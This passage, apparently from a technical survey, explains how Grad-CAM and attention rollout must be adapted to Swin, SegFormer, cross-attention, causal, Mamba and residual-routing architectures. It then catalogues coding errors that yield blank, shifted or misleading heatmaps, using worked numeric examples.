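Rollout needs much more work. The first stage has 3,136 tokens in 64 windows, and each window has its own 49 by 49 attention matrix. To get one matrix for the layer, one sorts the tokens by window, places the small matrices along the diagonal, and undoes the sorting:

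$$A_\ell = P_\ell^\top \,\mathrm{diag}(A_{\ell,1},\dots,A_{\ell,64})\,P_\ell .$$

The permutation $P_\ell$ is different in layers with shifted windows. Patch merging then needs a rectangular matrix with 784 rows and 3,136 columns, in which each row gives a weight of 1/4 to four neighbouring tokens. With $R_s$ for the rollout within stage $s$ and $M_s$ for the merging step after it, the full product is

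$$R = R_4\,M_3\,R_3\,M_2\,R_2\,M_1\,R_1 .$$

It has 49 rows and 3,136 columns. Averaging the rows, as the classifier averages the tokens, gives a 56 by 56 map.

In a simple example, a row of four tokens has windows {1, 2} and {3, 4}, with uniform attention inside each window. In the next layer, the windows shift so that tokens 2 and 3 share one, while tokens 1 and 4 attend only to themselves. Tokens 1 and 2 are then merged. Under rollout's rule, the merged token's weights on the four original tokens are 0.47, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.03. Without the shifted layer, the last two weights would be zero.

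The weight of 1/4 is an assumption, like the equal average over heads. The real merging layer concatenates four vectors and applies a learned linear map, which can give all the weight to one neighbour. The extended map therefore shows possible routes under fixed rules for the residual path and for merging, and it still does not depend on the class.

### SegFormer: fewer keys than queries

SegFormer is a transformer that labels every pixel of an image. It saves computation by using fewer keys and values than queries. In *CanopyFormer*, Fernando, Ginige and colleagues (2026) used SegFormer's smallest version to map forest in aerial images of 256 by 256 pixels. The first stage has 4,096 tokens but only 64 keys, because the network shrinks the key grid eightfold in each direction.

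The attention matrix is then 4,096 by 64, so one can't add an identity matrix to it or multiply it by the next layer's matrix. The second and third stages have the same problem, with matrices of 1,024 by 64 and 256 by 64. Only the fourth stage has a square matrix, with as many keys as queries.

A reduction matrix like the one for Swin's merging would make the product possible. Fernando and colleagues instead limited rollout to the two layers of the fourth stage. As in GAE, they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of a score with respect to that weight. The score was the total forest probability over all output locations. SegFormer has no [CLS] token, so they averaged the result over all 64 query rows.

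The resulting map describes only the last stage. SegFormer's decoder also receives features directly from the earlier stages, so the map misses some of the evidence used in the prediction. To estimate how much this matters, Fernando and colleagues correlated the raw attention in each stage with the forest masks. The correlation was at most 0.19 in the first three stages and 0.52 in the fourth, and they concluded that leaving out the earlier stages mainly removes irrelevant signal. But the correlation measures localisation, and early features could matter to the prediction without resembling the mask.

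The deletion test by Fernando and colleagues is more informative. They had trained one version of the network to make its map match the forest, which raised the thresholded map's coverage of the forest from 3% to 75%. Removing the quarter of patches with the highest map values lowered that network's forest score by only 12.1%, compared with 33.0% for random patches. In the ordinary network, the map did about as well as random order. They suggest that the trained map covers the interior of the canopy, where neighbouring patches support the same prediction, but they didn't test this. The experiment used one training run of each network and can't separate the effect of the missing stages from rollout's other faults.

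Every SegFormer stage has a spatial grid that Grad-CAM can use, so the method needs no new matrices. The user still has to choose which output pixels to include in the score, because a map for the whole forest explains a different output than a map for one pixel.

### Vision Transformers that pool their patch tokens

Wall and colleagues note that many Vision Transformers don't rely on [CLS], and that Grad-CAM may then have to follow the network's own pooling. If the classifier averages the patch tokens, every location again counts equally, and each channel has the same weight everywhere. Reshaping the tokens supplies the grid. The remaining condition, that each cell corresponds to nearby pixels, still isn't met, because the tokens have exchanged information across the whole image.

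The position of the last layer normalisation also affects Grad-CAM. If the network normalises each token and then averages, as in Swin, Grad-CAM on the normalised tokens equals CAM. If it averages first, the gradients are still equal in every cell, but because doubling the average token leaves the score unchanged, the map's values before the ReLU add up to almost zero, however high the score is. A high value means that the patch moves the average token towards the class, and the values don't divide the score between patches.

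Some networks, such as SigLIP, pool with attention. A learned query gives patch $i$ a weight $p_i$. With one head and a linear classifier, the score is $\sum_i p_i\,(w\cdot v_i)$. This has the same form as the earlier two-patch example, so Grad-CAM again replaces the patches' weights with their mean.

For average pooling and attention pooling, rollout can replace the [CLS] row with a sum of the final tokens' rollout rows, weighted by how much the readout uses each token. Suppose two patches have final rollout rows of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). Averaging them gives a map of (0.45, 0.55), so patch 2 scores higher. A pooling query with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives (0.65, 0.35), so patch 1 scores higher, although the attention layers are the same.

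### Networks that combine convolution and attention

Some convolutional networks have attention modules that produce no attention matrix. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested a ResNet-18 with one such module, CBAM, after each of its four stages. CBAM computes one multiplier between 0 and 1 for each channel and another for each location, and multiplies the feature map by both. These multipliers don't represent which location drew information from which, so there are no attention matrices for rollout to multiply.

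Grad-CAM works on such a network, provided the target layer comes after the last multiplier. Suppose two cells have equal activations but location multipliers of 0.9 and 0.1. If average pooling follows, the first cell contributes nine times as much as the second. A map taken after the multiplication shows this ratio. A map taken before the multiplication shows the two cells as equal, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients across locations. This ignores how the multipliers themselves depend on the activations.

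Other hybrids feed a convolutional feature map into a transformer, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues did in one variant. Rollout then starts from the convolutional cells, each of which already depends on a wide area of the image, and leaves out the layers that produced them. Grad-CAM can use the convolutional grid, but its gradients have passed through all the attention layers, so the locations no longer count equally and the map doesn't represent the whole network accurately.

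### Vision-language models

CLIP encodes images and text separately and compares two summary vectors, so a heatmap for CLIP maps its image encoder, with the vectors' similarity as the score. Other image-text models, such as BLIP, use cross-attention to let each word gather information from the image. The words supply the queries, and the image patches supply the keys and values.

Wall and colleagues point out that only the normalised image input and the attention matrix keep the image grid in a cross-attention block. The image input has a row for each patch, and the attention matrix has a row for each word and a column for each patch. Everything after the attention step has one row per word, so it can't be arranged into an image.

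The image input gives one map for the whole score. The attention matrix gives a separate map for each word. For word $j$ and head $h$, one averages the gradients of the score $y$ over the $N$ image patches and uses the result to weight that word's attention:

$$\alpha_{h,j} = \frac1N\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ji}}, \qquad L_{j,i} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{h,j}\,A^h_{ji}\Big).$$

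For the word "dog", suppose head 1 puts 0.8 of its attention on the dog and 0.2 on the grass, while head 2 puts 0.1 on the dog and 0.9 on the grass. If the average gradients are 1 for head 1 and −0.5 for head 2, the dog gets 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 and the grass gets 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25, which the ReLU sets to zero. The map for each word is a combination of its raw attention maps. With only one head, it would be the raw attention, or blank if the average gradient were negative.

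These maps can go blank in later layers for the same reason as in ViT's last layer. BLIP can score how well a caption matches a picture using the text's [CLS] token. In an early layer, picture information added to the token "dog" can still reach [CLS] through the next self-attention step. No self-attention follows the last cross-attention step, so the gradient there is exactly zero for every token except [CLS].

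One can still get a map there by weighting the heads by the [CLS] gradients and displaying the attention of "dog". In the last layer, this map shows where "dog" attended in the heads that mattered for [CLS]. The network didn't use that attention for its score, so changing it would alter the map but not the answer. In an example with BLIP, Wall and colleagues found that the map changed substantially with both the word and the layer chosen.

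For rollout, the cross-attention matrix has the wrong shape, since it has as many rows as words and as many columns as patches. Listing the words and patches together makes the matrix square. If $A_\times$ is the cross-attention matrix, the rollout factor is

$$\hat A = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 I & \tfrac12 A_\times\\ 0 & I\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top rows update the words with the usual half-and-half rule, and the bottom rows leave the patches unchanged. Multiplying these factors with those for attention among words and among patches traces routes from the image to the text's [CLS] token. The result has the same faults as ordinary rollout, and some of the weight in the [CLS] row falls on words instead of the image.

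### Causal language models

Most language models that generate text use a causal mask. The mask gives every later position a weight of exactly zero (*Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors*, 2026). The attention matrices are still square, so rollout runs without changes.

But its weight drifts towards the first token, as Herasimchyk and colleagues showed. For three tokens that spread their attention evenly over the permitted positions, the last token's rollout is:

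| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 12 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

No layer in this example prefers the first token. The mask and the repeated multiplication are enough to give it 94% of the weight.

If a model places image patches in reading order and applies the same mask to them, the drift is towards the top-left corner of the image. High scores there would then be weak evidence that the corner mattered.

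A text-only model has no image grid, but Grad-CAM can still compute a score for each word. The model predicts the next word from the last position, so the gradients at all other positions are zero at the output of the final layer, as they are for the patches in ViT.

### State-space models

State-space models replace attention with a running state that the network updates one token at a time. In *Mamba*, the best-known family, the update depends on the input. For one channel with a single number as its state,

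$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t .$$

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, expanded this recurrence and found that each output is a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs. The weight of input $j$ in output $i$ is

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = c_i\,(a_i a_{i-1}\cdots a_{j+1})\,b_j .$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = c = 1$ at every step, the third output is 0.25 times the first input, plus 0.5 times the second, plus the third. The weights for all the outputs form a square matrix with zeros above the diagonal, like a causal attention matrix. If the state has more than one number, each matrix entry is the sum of the weights calculated for each number.

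The hidden matrices differ from attention in ways that matter for rollout. Their rows needn't sum to one, their entries can be negative, and each channel has its own matrix. The smallest Vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while the comparable transformer, DeiT-Tiny, has three attention heads.

Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels, add the identity matrix and multiply the results across layers. If a patch has a weight of 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another, the average is zero even if both channels affected the class score. For vision models that scan the image in both directions, they add the matrices for the two scans, so the combined matrix includes later tokens as well as earlier ones.

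They don't rescale the sum, so the residual path's share is no longer fixed at one half. In the example, the third row sums to 1.75 before adding the identity, which would give the hidden matrix 64% of the total. This percentage depends on the network, but it doesn't measure the true share because the calculation omits other operations that change the size of the output.

A Mamba block also contains a short convolution, activation functions and a gate that multiplies the output. If the gate for the third token is zero, nothing from 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gets through. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, include these parts by writing the block as

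$$y = W\,\tilde\alpha\,Z\,M\,x,$$

where $M$ holds shifted copies of the convolution filter, $Z$ the effect of the activation function and $W$ the gate. For a given input, this reproduces how the block mixes tokens within each channel, leaving aside linear maps that act on one token at a time. It treats $W$, $\tilde\alpha$ and $Z$ as constants, although all three depend on the input.

Wolf and colleagues found that the fuller matrices gave better explanations than the earlier version for both images and text. They derived similar matrices for other models without standard attention, including Mamba-2, Griffin and RWKV. A class-specific map still needs gradients or relevance scores, which Ali and colleagues added in a separate method based on Transformer Attribution.

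In a vision state-space model with a [CLS] readout, as in ViT, the target layer for Grad-CAM must come before the last step that mixes tokens.

Some recent language models combine a running state with attention. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), one design from the company Moonshot uses three layers that keep a fixed-size state for every layer of global attention. Rollout over the global layers alone would miss three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens.

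### Residual connections that choose what to keep

Two recent designs, Attention Residuals and hyper-connections, replace the plain residual path that rollout represents with an identity matrix. Raschka explains in *attention residuals* that Attention Residuals select outputs from earlier depths, while hyper-connections mix several streams at the current depth.

Moonshot introduced its design in *Attention Residuals* (2026). In an ordinary transformer, the input to a layer is the sum of the original token vector and all earlier layer outputs, each with a weight of one. Moonshot's version gives them learned weights that sum to one:

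$$h_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\alpha_{i\to\ell}\,v_i, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\alpha_{i\to\ell}=1 .$$

Here $v_0$ is the original token vector and $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, with attention and MLP steps counted as separate layers. The weights come from a softmax and differ between tokens because they depend on the vectors being combined.

A small example shows why adding the identity fails. Suppose [CLS] attends only to patch 1 in the first attention layer and only to patch 2 in the second, while the patches attend only to themselves. With the MLPs left out, ordinary rollout assigns 0.25 to [CLS], 0.25 to patch 1 and 0.5 to patch 2. But if the final step weights the original [CLS] vector by 0.1, the first layer's output by 0.7 and the second's by 0.2, the correct values under rollout's other simplifications are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Patch 1 then ranks above patch 2, even though the attention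 matrices are the same.

No other constant in place of one half would fix this, because a layer can reach back past its predecessor. One has to store a rollout matrix for every earlier output and combine them with the recorded depth weights:

$$R(h_\ell)=\sum_i D_{i\to\ell}\,R(v_i), \qquad R(v_\ell)=A_\ell\,R(h_\ell).$$

The diagonal matrix $D_{i\to\ell}$ holds each token's weight for output $i$, and $A_\ell$ is the identity for an MLP. If all depth weights equal one, the recursion reduces to the product of $I + A_\ell$. If the weights instead sum to one, so do the rows, and the artificial factor of one half is no longer needed. The recursion still leaves out value vectors and differences between heads.

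*Attention Residuals* reports that, in a model with 16 attention and 16 MLP layers, each layer usually gave most weight to the output of the layer just before it. The original token vector also kept noticeable weight throughout, and some layers drew heavily on much earlier outputs. The paper measures language-model performance and doesn't test heatmaps.

Large models use a version that uses fewer resources by adding up layer outputs within each block and selecting only between blocks. *DepthBench* (2026) found that layers in the first block give almost no weight to the running sum and mostly read the original token vector. Ordinary rollout would multiply the attention of these layers as if each had read the previous one's output, which adds indirect routes that the network barely uses.

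Large models already use these connections. Kimi (2026) lists them in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts images and text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another language model that uses the block version.

Hyper-connections keep several vectors for each token, called streams. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write the update as

$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\text{res}}_\ell X_\ell + (H^{\text{post}}_\ell)^\top F(H^{\text{pre}}_\ell X_\ell),$$

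where the rows of $X_\ell$ are one token's streams and $F$ is the attention or MLP layer. $H^{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input, $H^{\text{post}}$ distributes the output, and $H^{\text{res}}$ takes the place of the identity. Without restrictions, the product of the $H^{\text{res}}$ matrices amplified signals by up to about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues therefore require non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one, which reduced the maximum to about 1.6.

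The restriction preserves the average of the streams, so a plain identity still describes how that average travels past a layer. But the layer's input can differ from the average. If stream 1 holds information from the dog and stream 2 holds information from the grass, $H^{\text{pre}}$ can select stream 1 alone, while rollout would assume an equal mixture. An accurate extension must track each stream separately, so its matrices need four times as many rows and columns for the four streams used by Xie and colleagues.

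*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using the restricted version in its language models. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) tests it in a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, so the problem isn't confined to text.

Grad-CAM can still be computed with both designs, because backpropagation follows the model's connections, but the target layer needs more care. With Attention Residuals, the last layer's output is only one of several sources for the final vector, so a map made from it leaves out evidence that arrived directly from earlier layers. With hyper-connections, each patch has several vectors, one per stream, so the user has to choose a stream or combine them.

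### Which method fits which design

The table's CAM entries assume a linear classifier. "Routes" are the paths that rollout would assign to information under all its other simplifications.

| Design | Grad-CAM | What rollout needs | What the rollout map shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Equals CAM on the normalised final grid | Block-diagonal matrices, permutations and merging matrices | Routes from small patches, assuming equal merging |
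| SegFormer | Has a grid, but needs a choice of output pixels | Reduction matrices, or only the fourth stage | With the fourth stage alone, routes within that stage |
| ViT with averaged patches | Equals CAM if normalisation comes before averaging | An average over the final rows | Routes to the average token |
| ViT with attention pooling | Defined, but averages away the pooling weights | The pooling weights as a final row | Routes to the pooled vector |
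| ResNet with CBAM | Equals CAM after the last multiplier | Undefined, as there is no attention matrix | No map |
| Convolution followed by a transformer | Defined on the convolutional grid, with unequal locations | Nothing extra for the transformer part | Routes from convolutional cells, not pixels |
| Cross-attention between text and image | One map from the image input, or one per word from attention | A joint list of words and patches | Routes from patches to words |
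| Causal language model | Scores for words, before the last attention step | Nothing extra | Routes that favour early tokens |
| Vision Mamba with [CLS] | Defined before the last mixing step | Reconstructed hidden matrices | Channel-averaged mixing, in which signs can cancel |
| Attention Residuals | Defined, but the last layer's output holds only part of the evidence | Recorded weights for every earlier output | Routes through the selected depths |
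| Hyper-connections | Defined after choosing or combining streams | A separate record for each stream | Routes through the mixed streams |

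## Implementation errors that give blank or misplaced maps

A heatmap can be wrong because of a coding error even when the method suits the network. Blank maps usually come from missing or zero gradients, and maps that miss the object entirely usually come from assigning tokens to the wrong image positions. Other errors produce a map that looks reasonable, and only a test with a known answer will reveal them. Correct code can also produce a blank map or an overlap score near zero.

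### Blank maps from Grad-CAM

To find the cause of a blank map, look at the gradient at the target layer before averaging it:

| Gradient at the target layer | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Gradients are off, or the tensor did not produce the score | Turn gradients on, or capture the right tensor |
| Zero at every patch but not at [CLS] | The target layer comes after the last attention step | Use the input to that step |
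| Zero or tiny everywhere | Saturated softmax or sigmoid | Use the raw class score |
| Ordinary size | The ReLU removed a negative map, or the map is constant | Inspect the map before the ReLU and before rescaling |

As shown earlier, if the classifier reads only [CLS], the gradients at every patch are zero in a target layer after the last attention step. Including [CLS] when averaging the gradients hides this problem. The average of 196 zeros and the [CLS] gradient is 1/197 of the [CLS] gradient, and rescaling the map removes the factor of 1/197. The map is therefore weighted by the [CLS] gradient instead of being blank.

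This probably caused the empty Grad-CAM panel that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* shows for its ViT-Tiny, a small Vision Transformer. The paper's supplement lists the last encoder layer as the target for its Grad-CAM test on this model. If that means the layer's output, every patch gradient was zero. The paper calls the empty panel "expected for a non-CNN architecture", but the lack of convolutions doesn't make the map blank, because Grad-CAM usually gives a visible map on such a network when it targets the input to the last attention step.

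The researchers deny an implementation error, but only for their convolutional networks. They checked that gradients were non-zero at the last attention module of their ResNet and the last dense block of their DenseNet. They report no such check for ViT-Tiny.

The blank map may also have distorted one of the wafer-inspection paper's conclusions. A blank map ranks no pixel above another, so the deletion test removes pixels in whatever order the software breaks ties. Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny had a deletion AUC of 0.492, close to the 0.480 for random order, while the last layer's raw attention scored 0.367. Based on this 0.125 difference, the paper attributes about 42% of rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM to reading the attention directly. If the Grad-CAM maps were blank, the difference compares attention with an arbitrary pixel order instead of a Grad-CAM explanation.

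### Gradients that are off or too small

PyTorch, which most of this code uses, tracks gradients only where something in the calculation requires them. People who adapt a trained network to a new task often freeze its early layers, which can turn gradients off at Grad-CAM's target layer. This happened in the PyTorch forum thread *Can't get Grad-CAM working on Sequential (backbone, clf) model*, where the Grad-CAM library received no gradients and stopped with an error. The poster got a map after turning gradients on for all parameters and the input, though the new code also used different target layers.

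Turning gradients on for the input alone is usually enough, because every later tensor then depends on something that requires a gradient. This doesn't help if the program runs the network in a mode that switches gradients off, as evaluation code often does, so that mode has to be removed.

A program that replaces missing gradients with zeros draws a blank map without warning, so an error message is better. The corrected code in the forum thread prints a warning if the map contains only zeros.

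A saturated output can also make the gradients vanish. If the target is a probability from a sigmoid, every gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$. At a raw score of 10, this factor is about 0.00005. At 20, the probability rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient is exactly zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens at a score of about 9.

Small gradients don't matter in themselves, because rescaling the map cancels a common factor. But many programs add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the hottest cell has a value of 0.1 when the target is the raw score. If the target is the sigmoid output instead, a score of 15 reduces this value to about 0.00000003. With a constant of 0.0000001 in the divisor, the cell is rescaled to 0.23 instead of 1, so the whole map looks faint. Using the raw score as the target avoids both the rounding and the faint map.

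### Negative and constant maps

Grad-CAM's ReLU produces a blank map whenever the weighted sum is negative everywhere, which can happen even if the network is confident. Suppose a network with average pooling has two cells and two classes. The "dog" values are −2 and −4, which average to a score of −3, and the "cat" values are −10 and −6, which average to −8. The network gives "dog" a probability of 99.3%, but the "dog" map is blank because neither cell raised the raw "dog" score.

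Using the difference between the two scores as the target gives 8 and 2, so the map is visible again. This map shows the evidence for "dog" as opposed to "cat", rather than what raised the "dog" score. Another option is to skip the ReLU and display negative values in a second colour.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested heatmaps on a network that detects AI-generated photographs. Grad-CAM returned an all-zero map for 7 of 200 photographs that contained AI edits. A wrong target layer would have produced 200 blank maps, so the ReLU is a more likely cause.

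Methods without gradients can have the same problem. RISE hides random parts of a photograph, runs the network on each version, and averages the masks, weighted by the network's output. Kuturin and colleagues used the detector's raw score as the weight, which is negative when the detector calls a photograph real. If the score stays negative under every mask, the RISE map has no positive values. With an early version of the detector, this was true of the maps for 96 of 100 edited photographs, the same 96 that the detector had called real. With a later version, only 5 of 200 maps had positive values, although the detector had recognised 75 of the photographs as edited, so missed detections don't fully explain the lack of positive values.

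Rescaling can also erase a map. The usual formula subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range:

$$L'(x,y) = \frac{L(x,y) - \min L}{\max L - \min L}.$$

If every cell has the value 2, min-max scaling gives 0/0, which most software stores as "not a number" and may draw as an empty picture. Adding a small constant to the divisor gives zero everywhere instead. In both cases, a map in which every location contributed equally looks the same as one in which no location contributed.

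The formula can also make noise look like evidence, because it stretches even a tiny range of values, such as 2 to 2.00001, over the full colour scale. To guard against both errors, the program should record the smallest and largest values before rescaling and reject the map if they are almost equal. Kuturin and colleagues rejected blank maps as invalid and reported how many valid maps each method produced. In a separate table covering every photograph, they scored each invalid map as zero, so that failing on difficult cases couldn't improve a method's results.

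### Attention weights that did not produce the output

In this study, a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that weights attention by its gradients produced no valid maps from 100 photographs with the early detector. The program received attention matrices from all 24 layers, and PyTorch had marked each one as requiring a gradient. But when the program requested the gradient of the score with respect to these matrices, PyTorch returned none for any layer.

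Kuturin and colleagues traced this to the returned attention matrices, which the network had computed on a path parallel to the one that produced its output. For example, a layer might use a fast routine for its output and then calculate the attention matrix again just to return it. Both calculations start from the same queries and keys, so the returned numbers can be correct. But the output doesn't depend on the returned matrix, so no gradient reaches it.

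Rollout still works in this situation because it needs only the attention weights, and the researchers got rollout maps from the same detector. The method's formula was probably not at fault either, since the method had scored 0.400 on the pointing game in an earlier run on a related detector.

Checking whether a matrix requires a gradient doesn't reveal the error, so the program has to request the gradient and stop if none is returned. Kuturin and colleagues suggest using a forward hook, a function that PyTorch runs when part of the network computes its output, to capture the matrix that the attention step actually uses. They did not try this correction.

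A hook can capture an attention matrix only if the network creates one. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic attention stores the full matrix in memory, while optimised versions rearrange the calculation to move less data. FlashAttention-2 does this by working through small blocks. The full matrices for one layer of ViT-Base would contain 12 × 197 × 197 = 465,708 weights, but FlashAttention-2 never holds them all at once, so a hook has no full matrices to capture.

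What happens when a program requests the weights depends on the library:

- PyTorch's fused attention function returns only the output. Its older multi-head attention module can return weights, but by default it averages them over heads, which makes them unsuitable for methods that weight each head separately.
- In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the `attn_implementation` argument selects the routine, and `eager` is the basic one. The documentation in *Add support for sdpa*, an update to the library, describes a warning followed by a switch to the basic routine when a user requests attention weights. Other versions stop with an error.
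- The image-model library timm uses fused attention where it is available. A hook on the dropout step after the softmax then records nothing, because the fused routine bypasses that step. The user has to turn fused attention off, preferably before building the model.

Missing attention matrices can make rollout blank too. If the hooks record nothing, a program that starts with the identity matrix and multiplies it by each recorded matrix returns the identity, whose [CLS] row is 1 for [CLS] and 0 for every patch. Checking that the number of recorded matrices equals the number of layers catches this error.

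Returned attention matrices can also look valid but be wrong. The Hugging Face forum post *Why are Llama2 attention weights not lower triangular?* reports weights from a language model in which no token should attend to later ones. The first token's row should have been 1 followed by zeros, but it gave the first token 0.3464 and spread the rest over the five later tokens. The row still summed to one, so it would have passed a row-sum check. Either these were not the weights the model used, or the model had run without its causal mask.

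### Maps in the wrong place

A Vision Transformer with 196 patches, one [CLS] token and four register tokens has 201 tokens. If the five special tokens come first, the patches are tokens 6 to 201. Code written for a network without registers may instead take tokens 2 to 197, which are the four registers and the first 192 patches. The program runs without an error because this selection also has 196 tokens.

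Each patch's value then appears four cells too far to the right, or 64 pixels with 16-pixel patches. Values pushed past the right edge wrap to the start of the next row. If an object covers columns 5 to 7, its heat appears in columns 9 to 11. The map and the object share no cells, so IoU is 0 even if the unshifted map matched the object exactly. If the object were six columns wide, it would still share two columns with the map, and IoU would be 2/10 = 0.2.

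The registers fill the first four cells of the top row. They often receive a lot of attention, so a bright streak in the top-left corner of every rollout map is a warning sign. The fix is to skip the number of non-patch tokens given in the model's configuration, instead of a fixed number. Code that skips one token and tries to arrange all the rest in a grid is safer than code that takes exactly 196, because 200 values don't fit a 14 by 14 grid and the program stops.

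Swapping rows and columns is harder to notice. It moves a patch from row 3, column 10 to row 10, column 3, but leaves a square object in the centre where it was. Photographs tend to have their subject in the centre, so many maps will look correct. If the grid isn't square, reading 14 rows of 20 values as 20 rows of 14 breaks up each row and usually produces diagonal streaks.

A related error leaves the channels on the wrong axis. Transformers usually store a table with one row per token and one column per channel, while Grad-CAM code for convolutional networks expects one grid per channel. With two patches and two channels, the table might be

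$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2\\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The correct grids are (1, 3) for channel 1 and (2, 4) for channel 2. Reshaping the table directly gives (1, 2) and (3, 4), so each supposed grid contains both channels of a single patch. In ViT-Base, the 196 × 768 entries fit into 768 grids of 14 × 14 in either order, so the software reports no error. The resulting pattern bears almost no relation to locations in the photograph.

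Swin already stores its tokens as a grid, but with the channels last. The wafer-inspection paper therefore moved the channels to the front before applying Grad-CAM. Without this step, Grad-CAM would process the model's final 2 by 2 grid with 768 channels as two channels on a 2 by 768 grid. The resulting map would show fine stripes when stretched over the image. Printing the map's shape before enlarging it reveals the error.

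### Maps stretched over a cropped photograph

Many programs crop a photograph before passing it to the network. For the detector that Kuturin and colleagues studied, the software resized the photograph so that its shorter side was 336 pixels, then kept the central 336-by-336-pixel square. The heatmap covers only that square, but the code that calculated the localisation scores stretched the heatmap over the whole photograph.

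If the resized photograph is 448 pixels wide and 336 high, cropping it to a central square removes 56 pixels from the left and right sides. A hot spot at the left edge of the square belongs 56 pixels into the photograph, but stretching the map across the whole photograph puts it at pixel 0. The two positions coincide in the middle, so the error barely affects a map that always highlights the centre but can ruin one that correctly finds an object near the left or right edge.

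The table shows this pattern in the scores before and after the correction, all from the same early detector and 368 edited photographs. Pixel AP is the heatmap's average precision in separating edited pixels from the rest. The region ensemble is the researchers' own method, which combines several maps based on connected regions.

| Map | Pixel AP, stretched | Pixel AP, corrected | Pointing game, stretched | Pointing game, corrected |
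|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 0.497 | 0.491 | 0.576 | 0.579 |
| Region ensemble | 0.398 | 0.489 | 0.364 | 0.530 |
| Random | 0.131 | 0.175 | 0.035 | 0.068 |

The region ensemble seemed clearly worse than always highlighting the centre when the maps were stretched, but the two had almost the same pixel AP after the correction. The code that drew the heatmaps had used the right crop, so looking at the pictures wouldn't have revealed the error in the scores.

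The correction is to place the heatmap inside the cropped square and mark the rest of the photograph as unseen. Of the 368 edited regions, 98 lay partly outside the square, and no heatmap could have covered those parts. Before the correction, a patch-based measure gave an edit entirely outside the crop a chance-level score of 0.5, although the score should have been undefined.

### Maps that look right but are wrong

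Rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices with each later layer on the left. Reversing the order gives a different map with no visible sign of an error. In the earlier two-layer example, the [CLS] row of the rollout gave patch 1 a weight of 0.26 and patch 2 a weight of 0.32. If each patch attends only to itself in the second layer, the reversed product gives them 0.38 and 0.20. The ranking of the patches has changed, but the row still sums to one.

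GMAR's published algorithm also uses the reverse order. A good check is to run the code on two small matrices that do not commute and compare the result with a hand calculation.

Reading the [CLS] column instead of the [CLS] row gives what each patch received from [CLS] rather than what [CLS] received from each patch. In the two-layer example, the patches received nothing from [CLS], so the column gives both of them zero. In a trained network, patches usually attend to [CLS], so the column's map may look plausible. The row always sums to one when it includes the [CLS] entry, but the column generally doesn't, and in the example it sums to 0.42.

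Special tokens can also distort a map if the program rescales it before removing them. The complete [CLS] row in the example is 0.42, 0.26 and 0.32. Removing [CLS] first and then rescaling gives the patches 0 and 1. Rescaling first gives them 0 and 0.375, because the [CLS] entry sets the maximum. At a threshold of 0.5, no patch is then hot, so IoU is 0. The pointing game and the deletion test are unaffected, because the order of the patches doesn't change. After correct rescaling, the hottest patch always has a value of exactly 1, which is easy to check.

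### Low overlap without a bug

An IoU near zero doesn't prove that a map is in the wrong place. Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025), in *TransUNet-GradCAM*, trained a network to outline diabetic foot ulcers in photographs. It has a convolutional encoder and decoder with six transformer layers between them. They compared Grad-CAM and attention rollout with the wounds that experts had marked in 200 photographs:

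| Measure | Grad-CAM | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the heat inside the wound | 0.871 | 0.102 |
| Pointing game | 0.959 | 0.866 |
| IoU after thresholding | 0.011 | 0.053 |

Grad-CAM's hottest point was inside the wound in 96% of the photographs, so a general shift of the map is very unlikely. But its IoU was only about 1%, lower than rollout's.

The threshold can account for this. Suppose a wound covers 20 of the 576 cells in a 24 by 24 grid, the size of the grid in the transformer layers. One wound cell has a value of 1, and the other 19 have 0.3. The remaining 556 cells share a total of 1 equally, so each has about 0.002. The share of heat inside the wound is 6.7/7.7 = 0.87, and the pointing game counts a hit. The IoU depends almost entirely on the rule for choosing the hot cells:

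| Rule | Hot cells | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.2 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Hottest 20% of cells | 115 | 0.17 |
| Hottest 50% of cells | 288 | 0.07 |

A high threshold keeps only the peak and leaves out most of the wound. A rule that keeps a fixed share of the image selects too large an area when the wound is small, so most of the hot cells must lie outside it. Asare and colleagues don't state which rule they used, so either effect could explain their scores.

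Other papers have also used thresholding rules that keep the maximum IoU low. The wafer-inspection paper marked the hottest half of each image when it compared heatmaps with defects on industrial products. If a defect covers 5% of the image, even a perfect ranking can reach an IoU of only 0.1. Kuturin and colleagues kept the hottest 20%. The median edit in their photographs covered 8.4% of the frame, which limits IoU to about 0.42 for an edit of that size. IoU scores from papers with different rules are therefore not comparable. Calculating IoU at many thresholds, or using average precision, avoids depending on one arbitrary threshold.

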